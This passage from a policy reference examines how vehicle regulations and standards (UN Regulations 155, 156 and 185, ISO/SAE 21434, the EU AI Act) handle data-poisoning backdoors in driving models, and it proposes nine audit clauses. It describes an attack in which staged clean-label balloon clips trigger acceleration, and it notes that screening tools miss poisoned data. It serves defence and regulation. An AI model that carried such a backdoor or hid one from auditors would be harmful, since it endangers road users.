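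UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, describes what a **safety case** should contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard covers machine learning and the data used for training and testing, so an assessor could use it to ask how the developer knows that nobody tampered with the data. It leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer and sets no minimum for the share of poisoned samples those methods must find.

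### Cybersecurity and software updates

UN Regulation 155 is binding in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. In the EU, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding, assessing and treating security risks. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must also show that it has dealt with the risks to each vehicle type.

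Paragraph 7.2.2.2 of UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to consider the threats listed in Annex 5 and "other relevant threats". The list includes staff abusing their access to servers and someone corrupting software before an update. It doesn't mention training data or poisoning.

An authority could still treat poisoning as one of the other relevant threats. Paragraph 7.2.2.5 would support that reading, because it requires the manufacturer to show how it manages its dependence on suppliers, which could include a labelling contractor. But Annex 5 covers servers related to vehicles in the field, which describes a server that receives fleet recordings better than a data centre that only trains models. A manufacturer could argue that its training cluster falls outside the list, and the regulation does not clearly settle the matter.

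Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary cybersecurity standard from 2021, to show that they meet Regulation 155. The full text is available only for purchase. According to its public scope statement, the standard covers the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, from early design to disposal. The statement doesn't mention training data.

The method at the heart of the standard could be applied to a dataset, though. For the balloon attack, the analysis might go like this:

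1. The team lists the training set as an asset worth protecting.
2. It describes the damage: a car accelerates towards a child.
3. It describes the threat: somebody adds 250 poisoned clips.
4. It traces possible attack paths, such as a staged scene that a fleet car records and the selection software keeps.
5. It rates how feasible each path is, considering the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need.
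6. It combines feasibility with the severity of the damage to get a risk level, then decides whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, share it or accept it.

The fifth step is the weak point because staging a scene takes almost no equipment, but its chance of planting a backdoor is unknown. Two competent teams could therefore rate the same attack path very differently, and a team that rates it as infeasible could accept the risk without searching any data for poisoned samples.

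UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. It requires manufacturers to identify every software version, keep data for checking its integrity, and assess whether an update affects an approved system. Paragraph 7.2.1.1 requires the "authenticity and integrity of software updates" to be protected against tampering. These checks would catch an intruder who replaced the model's weights during delivery to the car, but a backdoored model that the developer trained and signed would pass because it is an authentic update. The regulation doesn't mention training data, so a manufacturer can record the model's version without recording which dataset produced it.

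Regulators have discussed how these rules apply to AI since at least 2022. That year the carmakers' association OICA supported the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects an approved function, according to *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. In September 2026, GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted further amendments to both regulations. GlobalAutoRegs describes the amendments as covering software identification, software updates and the scope of Regulation 155, and doesn't mention training data.

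### The new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules have two versions: UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26, for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Both cover systems that do all the driving within stated limits, including those that prompt a person to take over at those limits. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

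Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice is more authoritative. A country can also accept the regulation without applying it from the first day, if it notifies the UN.

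The EU will probably add the UN regulation to its type-approval system soon afterwards, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers would then need approval under the regulation to sell vehicles with automated driving systems in the EU.

The regulation relies less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. A co-chair of the drafting group explained when presenting it in March 2026 that it depends mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). Each could help with poisoned data, but none would do so automatically.

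**The safety management system** is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to control safety from design to disposal. The approval authority or its technical service audits this system. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the examiner would check that the safety policy sets out principles, recognises the risks of the work, describes who is responsible and shows commitment to safety. The guidance also covers staff skills, and "training" there refers to training people. A company's safety policy could meet these criteria even if the company had no procedure for finding poisoned clips.

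**The safety case** has to show that the system presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer supports it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and the authority reviews it. A backdoor would be an unreasonable risk by any sensible reading, so the rule prohibits the result of a successful attack. But a manufacturer who doesn't know about the backdoor can honestly present a safety case full of good test results.

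**In-service monitoring** starts once the cars are on the road. The manufacturer tracks their performance and reports significant safety events to the authorities, and each car stores data about its automated driving. If cars started accelerating near balloons, these records would help investigators find the pattern. But monitoring can reveal a backdoor only after something has triggered it, possibly causing a crash.

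The published descriptions of the rules don't list training data as a subject. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the American vehicle regulator NHTSA, divides the draft UN rules into general driving requirements, interaction with users, duties of the manufacturer, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. Training data could come up under several of these, particularly the manufacturer's duties.

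The guidance document that explains the two regulations doesn't cover data provenance or poisoning either, judging by GlobalAutoRegs' list of its topics. GRVA submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 for WP.29's session later that month. The listed topics range from definitions and approval procedures to test environments and the structure of the safety case. Adding provenance and poisoning to the guidance would have a limited effect, because the May draft explained the rules "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

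The new framework prohibits self-modifying AI, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, which makes a data audit easier. If a car can't change its own model while driving, each release has a fixed set of training data that auditors can examine before the cars receive the model. The developer can still train the next release on clips collected from the fleet, so an attacker could still introduce poisoned samples through that data.

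Mondaq also reports that the safety obligations apply to suppliers, software developers and service providers. This could give a carmaker grounds to ask a supplier about its data, but that wouldn't help with downloaded weights whose training data the supplier has never seen.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK noted in autumn 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. A rule to keep poisoned samples out of training data would need a matching assessment provision, because it would have little effect if examiners weren't instructed to check the data.

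### Countries without type approval

Global Technical Regulation 26 has almost the same technical content but much less legal force. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law. According to NHTSA, a country that finds it can't do so notifies WP.29 in writing and gives the reason.

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems. In July 2026 NHTSA instead began updating its voluntary guidance, which manufacturers can legally ignore. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. The possible chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists include safety management, safety cases, and the monitoring, recording, reporting and governance of data. The last might cover training data, though its title suggests that it is mainly about data from cars in use.

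China's delegate told GRVA in January 2026 that China was writing a national regulation based on the draft UN text, with additional and more detailed provisions. Such a regulation could cover training data even if the UN text does not.

### The EU's own approval rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates Regulation 185, sets binding type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. An amendment in March 2026 made unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

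The same amendment strengthened the manufacturer's duties towards its supply chain. Under the new point 5.7, the safety management system must cover "any organization involved in the development, manufacturing, or in-use deployment" of the driving system. The manufacturer does this through contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system, as set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

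That wording probably covers a labelling contractor, since labelling is part of developing the model. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download is a harder case, because it may not know who its users are and has no contract with them. Point 5.7 is about safety management in general and doesn't mention data. A carmaker could include a right to inspect labels and records of uploads in its supply contracts, but point 5.7 doesn't require this.

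### What the AI Act says about poisoning

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the clearest wording on poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)".

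Those two phrases cover the two main ways a backdoor can enter a driving model, through the developer's own data, as with the 250 balloon clips, or through downloaded weights that already contain one. The article requires detection as well as prevention, so a locked database might not be enough to comply. It doesn't specify how to detect poisoning, how much of it to find or who should check.

Article 10 also requires developers to have suitable practices for managing data, covering matters such as how they collected it and where it came from. The data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. A provenance record would help a developer meet these requirements.

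Most of this doesn't bind carmakers directly. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, and Articles 10 and 15 aren't among them. Section B includes the EU's two main laws on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. The EU already had a detailed approval system for vehicles and wanted to avoid adding a second one.

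The Act also affects vehicles indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two vehicle laws so that when the Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components under them, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15. For a ban on poisoned training clips to apply to carmakers this way, the Commission would have to write a vehicle rule about AI, decide that the rule should cover poisoning, and choose its wording. Because the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account, it has a lot of freedom in deciding whether to cover poisoning and how to word the rule.

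The valet-parking amendment shows how much depends on those choices. The Commission adopted it under Article 11(2) of the vehicle safety law, one of the powers the new duty covers. The duty didn't yet apply in March 2026, and the amendment covers matters such as safe distances, deactivation and test scenarios rather than training data. The next rule adopted under the same power will better show how seriously the Commission takes the duty.

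In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Article 15 won't bind even the products it covers directly, and vehicle regulators will have little enforcement experience to learn from.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models may be useful sooner. A supplier of such a model must give companies that build on it some information about its training data, including its type, its source and how the supplier selected and cleaned it. A driving developer that fine-tunes a general vision-language model could use this information in an audit, but it would be a summary too coarse to reveal 250 poisoned samples. Free and open-source models are exempt unless the Act considers them powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. A model built only for driving may not count as general-purpose.

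### Work under way at the UN

WP.29 adopted *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Road Vehicles* before it had a group devoted to the subject, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An earlier draft recommended that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that updates not significantly change a certified function without recertification. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of that draft doesn't mention poisoned data, and the draft's advice on validation would help little against a backdoor.

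Germany and the UK proposed a dedicated working group in March 2025, and it first met that August. In its first months it collected definitions, research papers and examples of AI in vehicles, and heard a presentation from ISO on ISO/PAS 8800. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a German guidance document and initial British views on what such guidance should contain. The group had reached its twelfth session by late October 2026. Its work has not yet produced a binding rule on training data.

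Four proposals put to the UN groups are particularly relevant to a data audit:

| Proposal | Date | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI guideline | January 2025 | How to derive security requirements for AI in vehicles and test them in practice | National technical guideline, presented to GRVA |
| French certification project | January 2025 | How to evaluate and certify automated transport systems with AI components | Presentation to GRVA |
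| WMG dataset assessment | September 2025 | How to assess the datasets behind automated driving systems | Proposed guidance |
| Dutch AI management system | October 2026 | How to regulate AI through a company's processes, including the data life cycle | Presentation to the AI group |

WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, is the only one of the four to make datasets its main subject. GRVA received two versions of WMG's proposal within a few days. A method for assessing datasets could check whether they cover enough situations, whether the labels are accurate, or whether anyone has tampered with them. The clean-label balloon clips would pass an assessment limited to the first two checks, so guidance on dataset quality would need to explicitly cover deliberate interference to be useful against poisoning.

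The guideline from BSI, Germany's information security office, is closer to the problem in that it starts from security. BSI's technical guidelines are recommendations unless a law or contract makes them binding. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA discussed the guideline at the same meeting as the French project, under a general agenda item on AI in vehicles. The French project is about certifying whole transport systems with AI parts, so training data could be at most one of many subjects.

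The Dutch proposal is the most ambitious. It would add an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new system would cover the data life cycle, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. The paper's title refers to a gap between AI and the current rules, which suggests that the Dutch authorities don't think the three existing systems cover AI well enough.

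The proposal is meant to avoid separate AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update, which would suit developers who retrain often. An examiner who confirms that the developer screens every new batch of clips for poisoned samples may do more good than one who tests a single release and never returns. But every update can bring in new poisoned samples, and under this system an update could reach the road without an outsider having looked at its data. The system's protection against poisoning would depend largely on whether the examiner measures how well the screening works or only confirms that a procedure exists.

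GRVA has also started a second phase of work on Regulation 185. Japan has asked GRVA to consider rules for end-to-end models because people can't easily see how such a model makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. A backdoor would make all three harder. Japan proposes identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements, then amending the rules, so binding text is probably years away.

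Other ideas from the second phase could support an audit of training data, although none refers to one. The European Commission wants a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, as a backdoor in a shared model would. It also wants common rules for auditing safety management systems and a clear process for reviewing an approval in response to monitoring findings.

The UK has suggested letting suppliers get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs lists expected benefits, including independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, and drawbacks, including unclear legal responsibility and suppliers withholding information. Withheld information is a serious drawback for a poisoning audit, because a carmaker that buys an approved system might have even less access to the system's training data than it does now.

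A separate workshop on putting the rules into practice held its first meeting on 15 October 2026, with Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs. It can recommend interpretations and suggest amendments. The association of TÜV testing companies and the carmakers' association OICA share the secretary's role, so both the future examiners and the firms they will examine take part.

### Where the gaps are

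The table covers existing instruments and those WP.29 has adopted. The last column lists what a poisoning audit would still need from each.

| Instrument | Legal force | Most useful part | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Dataset life cycle and assurance arguments | Any heading on deliberate interference with data |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Method for finding weaknesses in a design that works as intended | Attacks, which its scope excludes |
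| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case that covers training data | A minimum recall for finding poison |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, but widely used to meet Regulation 155 | Step-by-step threat analysis | Clear coverage of training data and the places that hold it |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where applied | Duty to consider "other relevant threats" and supplier risks | Poisoning in the list of threats |
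| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where applied | Identification and integrity of each software version | A link from the model to the data that trained it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding where applied, from about 30 January 2027 | Audited safety management and a reviewed safety case | A stated duty to check training data, and a way to assess it |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | None until a country adopts it | The same technical approach as Regulation 185 | The same duty, and national laws to give it force |
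| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding | Safety management that reaches suppliers | Any mention of data in the supplier duty, and a way to reach publishers of free weights |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Not directly binding on vehicles | Names data poisoning and model poisoning | A vehicle rule that carries the requirement over |

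## How to write the audit into an assurance standard

Requirements that fill the gaps in the vehicle rules must be worded so that an examiner can apply them. One general security framework already requires companies to check training data for poisoned samples, so its wording is a useful starting point.

### Why two auditors could disagree

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' information security, sets a requirement for training data, fine-tuning data and documents that software adds to a model's prompt. Before using this data, the company must check it for "suspicious unexpected values or patterns which could be adversarial or malicious in nature", such as poisoned samples, and remove what it finds. It can use statistics, manual inspection or automated tools.

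Suppose a developer's reviewers open 1,000 of its million clips and find nothing. One auditor could pass the developer because the reviewers used a permitted method before training began. Another could fail it because, if 250 clips were poisoned, the reviewers had only about a 22% chance of opening even one. The wording allows both verdicts because it doesn't specify how much data to check or what size of attack the check must be able to find.

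The assessment procedures don't settle it either. Assessors examine policies, procedures and samples of the work, and calculate the percentage of the requirement's four parts that the company has some way of measuring. On that test, a company that measured its recall at 10% appears to do as well as one that measured it at 95%.

### Requirements with a pass or fail rule

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm write dataset requirements that leave much less room for argument. One example requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated:

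$$\text{Pass} \Leftrightarrow (\text{images} \ge 10{,}000)\ \text{and}\ (\text{annotated images} = \text{images})$$

Test cases show how the 10,000-image rule works. A dataset of 11,000 annotated images passes, but one of 9,000 fails, as does one of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated. Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden, so a sample at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. Reviewers trace each requirement to a safety requirement for the AI system, which lets them ask why the threshold is 10,000 images.

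Two auditors would probably agree on these results, but the balloon dataset would pass the annotation rule because every poisoned clip has a label. Abbaspour and colleagues leave dataset security to future research. Precise rules can also be bad. For example, the 70% limit, applied strictly, would reject a correctly labelled child who is 80% hidden behind a van.

Numbers don't always make a requirement clear. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a traffic-sign detector. Where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means it must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames, but an auditor could read it as forbidding only false detections that are more than 99% likely.

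### Prescribing methods or measured results

A standard can name the detectors that developers must run, or it can set a required result and let developers choose how to reach it. Naming a detector makes compliance easy to plan and check, which helps small suppliers. But the detector may not work on their data. TraceGuard's average recall fell from 98% to 28% with one change of encoder, and a developer who got the lower figure could still truthfully report having run TraceGuard.

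*Malice in Agentland* (2025) planted backdoors in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as using websites. Off-the-shelf screening tools failed to detect the poisoned fine-tuning data, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones. A rule that required only a screening tool and a performance test would have passed the backdoored agents.

Named methods also become outdated faster than regulations can be amended. The UN group working on Regulation 185 expects intermediate drafts of its next amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. By then, attackers will have had years to study a detector published in 2026.

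A required recall rate doesn't depend on a particular detector, so it can stay in force longer than a requirement to use one. But testers can measure recall only for poisons they know how to make. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes data auditing as "significantly underdeveloped" and lists three kinds of attack as having no known detection technique. One is the inductive backdoor, in which a model learns a trigger that never appears in its training data.

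The most workable choice is to require measured results where a test exists and procedures where none does, as with provenance. The binding text would set the required recall, because the UN guidance document can't create new obligations. A public laboratory could keep the list of test poisons separately and revise it every year, and the guidance document could refer to that list.

A recall threshold would be unusual in the UN rules, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, put less weight on pass/fail criteria than on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance metric. A measured recall could still serve as evidence in a safety case.

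### Draft clauses on threats, records and screening

The nine clauses below are this reference's own proposal. No standards body has reviewed them, and trials on driving data should correct the numbers.

> **Clause 1: Threat model.** The developer shall list every route by which someone could alter the training data, labels, base model or training run, and state for each what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. For each route into the data, the developer shall also state the smallest number of poisoned samples that the audit must detect. This number shall be 250 or fewer unless the approval authority accepts evidence for a higher one.

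*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also describes attackers in measurable terms, specifying the number of corrupted training samples, the size of the changes to inputs and labels, and any change to the input at test time. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the model's design, data and training settings, which is a sensible default for an audit too.

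The clause sets a fixed number of clips because a percentage would let the tolerated attack grow with the dataset. A limit of 0.025% would allow 250 poisoned clips in a dataset of one million, but 2,500 in one of ten million. The figure of 250 comes from experiments on language models, so it is only a placeholder for driving.

The entry for the staged balloon might read: "Anyone on the road; 250 clips; can place objects but not edit files or labels; knows the published detectors but not the contents of the seeded test."

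> **Clause 2: Provenance.** Every training sample shall have a signed record of its source, hash and later changes. The developer shall leave out any sample without this record, unless a named person approves an exception. The number of exceptions shall not exceed one-tenth of the smallest attack size in Clause 1. For data older than this requirement, the record may begin on the date of signing, and the developer shall screen that data as a separate source.

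A target of 99.9% coverage would leave 1,000 of a million clips undocumented, and all 250 poisoned clips in the balloon attack could be among them. With a limit of 25 exceptions, at least 225 of those 250 would need a record. The last sentence is for developers who can't reconstruct the history of old recordings.

> **Clause 3: Screening.** Before training, the developer shall screen the whole dataset with at least two methods that use different information and don't share an encoder or base model.

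An image-text filter combined with a check of each answer against the car's measured speed would meet this requirement, but two filters that both compare images with text wouldn't. The seeded test should also measure how often the two methods miss the same samples.

### Draft clauses on testing and flagged samples

> **Clause 4: Seeded test.** For each kind of data poison in Clause 1, a tester who meets Clause 7 shall hide test poisons in a copy of the data. The audit passes for that kind if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its recall is at least 95%. The tester shall set the number of poisons and permitted misses in advance, and shall report the false-positive rate and every attempt. If the audit fails for any kind, the developer shall show by other means that a missed poison of that kind is very unlikely to cause serious injury.

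The statistics are the ones already worked out for seeded tests. Qualcomm's format of test cases makes the rule easier to apply:

| Test poisons hidden | Misses allowed in advance | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 59 | Pass |
| 59 | 0 | 58 | Fail |
| 58 | 0 | 58 | Fail (too few poisons) |
| 93 | 1 | 92 | Pass |
| 93 | 1 | 91 | Fail |
| 59 near-copies of one clip | 0 | 59 | Fail (not independent) |

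For detectors that look for groups, the rows count whole runs instead of single clips.

To keep developers from tuning their detectors to the test, the tester should change the poisons each time and include at least one kind the developer hasn't seen, with its result reported separately. A developer can also pass without a good audit by making repeated attempts. An audit with a true recall of 94% has only a 2.6% chance of finding all 59 poisons in one attempt, but a 23% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Readers can allow for this if they see every attempt.

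The clause needs its last sentence because some poisons may be undetectable in practice. No published test shows that a detector can find staged clean-label clips in driving data. A rule requiring 95% recall on such clips might ban every learned driving model or encourage developers to leave these attacks out of the threat model.

> **Clause 5: Flagged samples.** The developer shall set flagged samples aside and keep them. Reviewers shall examine enough of them to have a 95% chance of examining at least one poisoned sample from an attack of the size in Clause 1. The developer may return a sample to the dataset if it records the reason. After any removal, the dataset shall still meet its coverage requirements. If reviewers confirm a poisoned sample, nobody shall train on the dataset until the developer has traced the sample's source and searched for related samples.

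Removing every anomaly, as HITRUST requires, could leave gaps in the data. Hawkins's example requires images for every workable combination of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscured signs and damaged signs. The listed values give up to 1,728 combinations, and the original dataset has about 52,000 images, an average of 30 per combination. Rare combinations probably have far fewer, so removing a few odd-looking images could leave the detector with no example of a damaged sign in heavy rain.

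### Draft clauses on models, auditors and repeat audits

> **Clause 6: Base models.** The developer shall record the exact version of every base model, adapter, teacher and labelling model, and scan each one before use. The developer shall compare the driving model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A supplier's audit counts only if it covers the same version and a threat model at least as strong. If the supplier withholds the training records, the developer shall show that a backdoor in that model is very unlikely to cause serious injury.

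Under the HITRUST framework, a company can rely entirely on its model supplier's assessment. That saves work when the supplier has audited the model well, but many publishers of free weights have not. Hawkins starts the sign detector from the weights of an autonomous truck's perception system, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. That similarity makes the weights useful for training but doesn't show that the weights are free of backdoors.

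> **Clause 7: Independence.** The harm that a wrong output could cause shall determine who runs the seeded test and reviews the audit.

| Possible harm | Minimum independence |
|---|---|
| The output can't affect how the vehicle drives | A separate team in the same company |
| A dangerous manoeuvre that an independent function reliably prevents in tests | An accredited testing body |
| Death or serious injury, with no such protection | An accredited testing body that also repeats part of the search and sends the full results to the approval authority |

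Small suppliers would object to the cost, and nobody has published a price for an audit of this kind. Exempting them would be risky, because attackers could target the companies that don't check. But small datasets take less time to search. At 30 seconds per clip, a reviewer could open every clip in a 5,000-clip fine-tuning set in about 42 hours, though they would still miss clean-label poison.

Sharing audits would reduce the cost further. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed mutual recognition of certificates for safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities and carmakers could recognize poisoning audits in the same way. A public library of test poisons would save each supplier from paying for its own.

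> **Clause 8: Records.** Before training, the developer shall deposit the signed manifest with an independent custodian and link it to the model's version number. The developer shall keep the audit results, flagged samples and saved weights for as long as any vehicle uses the model, and for ten years afterwards. The public report shall describe the audit's scope and results without disclosing recordings or working triggers.

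Depositing only hashes and letting auditors work on the developer's premises would protect most trade secrets. The law would also have to protect the full results the authority receives. The Commission's October proposals include confidentiality rules for monitoring data, and the UK has listed the limited scope of the existing confidentiality provisions as an issue for the next amendments. If privacy law requires the developer to delete a recording, the developer can keep its hash and a note of the deletion.

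> **Clause 9: Repeat audits.** The developer shall repeat the affected checks after any of these events:
>
> - training that changes the model's weights
> - a new data source, base model or labelling model
> - a security breach at the developer or a supplier
> - a confirmed poisoned sample
> - an addition to the official list of test poisons
> - a cluster of unexplained incidents that share an object, place or situation
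>
> The developer shall repeat the whole audit at least once a year.

The first event is consistent with a UN working document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, in which a retrained model counts as a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment, followed by a controlled update under Regulation 156. The yearly audit is meant to catch slow poisoning, such as an attacker adding five clips a week.

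Developers can notice a cluster of incidents before any crashes occur. The Commission tested simple warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Such a measure could reveal that cars repeatedly get into dangerous situations on one street, but investigators would still have to notice the balloon.

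### A safety case for a model that advises manoeuvres

In a hypothetical example, a developer downloads a vision-language model and fine-tunes it on 200,000 clips. The model sends the car's planning software a recommendation to accelerate, maintain speed, slow down, stop or change lane. A separate braking function can stop the car without input from the model.

The UN rules call for a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A fourth column for remaining doubt makes it harder to hide the weak points. The main claim here is that poisoned training data doesn't create an unreasonable risk of serious injury. Three smaller claims support it:

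| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning data contains no attack of the listed kinds | Every clip has a known history, and two unlike methods screened them all | Signed records with 12 exceptions; 59 of 59 mislabelled test clips found; no poison confirmed among the flagged clips | The audit found only 31 of 59 clean-label test clips, and unknown kinds were not tested |
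| The base model has no backdoor that affects driving | Scans and comparisons would reveal many known types | No suspicious trigger before or after fine-tuning; no roadside object had an unusual effect | The supplier keeps its training data private, and scans can miss physical triggers |
| A missed poison is very unlikely to cause serious injury | Braking and speed limits don't depend on the model | No collision in 299 trials with forced advice to accelerate | The trials didn't cover swerves or unnecessary stops |

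The audit fails the recall requirement for clean-label poison, and nobody outside the supplier can check the base model's training data. Under Clauses 4 and 6, the safety case therefore depends heavily on the third claim. If the developer can't support that claim, the model shouldn't be approved for this use, however good the other results are.

This argument fits within existing guidance. Hawkins lists the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements, which include evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", and a backdoor is an unintended function. Developers must also take measures during design or development to reduce the risk from AI errors, and argue that those measures work.

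### What independent braking can limit

The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ the deceleration. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds, the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s², and the braking function detects a child 15 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 9.3 metres and stops in time.

If a balloon has already made the model accelerate the car to 15 metres per second, the car needs 18.6 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). The braking function therefore also needs a separate speed limit, such as 10 metres per second on streets where the map shows that pedestrians are likely.

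Testers can check this protection without knowing the trigger. They replace the model's advice with "accelerate" in many different scenes, on a test track or in simulation, and count the collisions. If none occurs in 299 independent trials, they can state with 95% confidence that the protection fails in no more than 1% of such scenes. If the test scenes resemble the real ones, a missed poison that caused 100 of these accelerations would then lead to at most about one collision on average.

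The protection has to be independent of the poisoned data. If the braking function uses a detector trained on the same labels, an attacker who removed the boxes around children near balloons could disable both systems. A function that uses radar and fixed rules to brake for any solid object in its path would avoid that weakness.

Braking also does not protect against a backdoor that makes the car stop for no reason on a motorway. Hawkins notes that unnecessary stops increase the risk of rear-end collisions, and this risk also limits how sensitive the braking function can be. The developer would need separate limits on sudden stops and lane changes, and separate trials for each.

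### Where each clause could go

Most of the clauses could be added to existing instruments:

| Clause | Most suitable place | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | ISO/SAE 21434 and the threat list in UN Regulation 155 | Training data as an asset, and poisoning as a threat |
| 2. Provenance | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 11, and the supplier duty in the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles | A signed record for every sample |
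| 3. Screening | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 11 | Screening as part of dataset verification |
| 4. Seeded test | The safety case under UN Regulation 185 | Measured recall, with its confidence level |
| 5. Flagged samples | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 11 | Rules for review, return and coverage |
| 6. Base models | Supplier risks in UN Regulation 155, and tool confidence in ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 15 | Scans and version records |
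| 7. Independence | The audit provisions of UN Regulation 185 | The table of harm and independence |
| 8. Records | UN Regulation 156 | A link from each software version to its training data |
| 9. Repeat audits | UN Regulation 156 and ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 14 | The list of events |

The UN group on AI in vehicles could also help with the threat model. Its April 2026 catalogue of AI risks includes a stage for specifying data, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the AI model advises a human driver who stays in control, Regulation 185 wouldn't apply, but the clauses might fit UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance and has sections on system validation, software identification and modifications.

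China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, so Chinese regulators would have to add the clauses separately. The standard, published in July 2026, applies to new types of automated vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Nobody has documented a poisoned model in a production vehicle, so carmakers could reasonably object to any mandatory audit, which is a good reason to introduce the clauses in stages. Provenance records and deposited manifests could come first, because they also help developers trace ordinary labelling mistakes and are hard to create afterwards. Seeded tests could begin as a reporting duty with no pass mark. Regulators would then have recall figures from real driving datasets before deciding whether 95% is achievable. The final UN drafts, due by January 2029, could include a threshold based on those figures.
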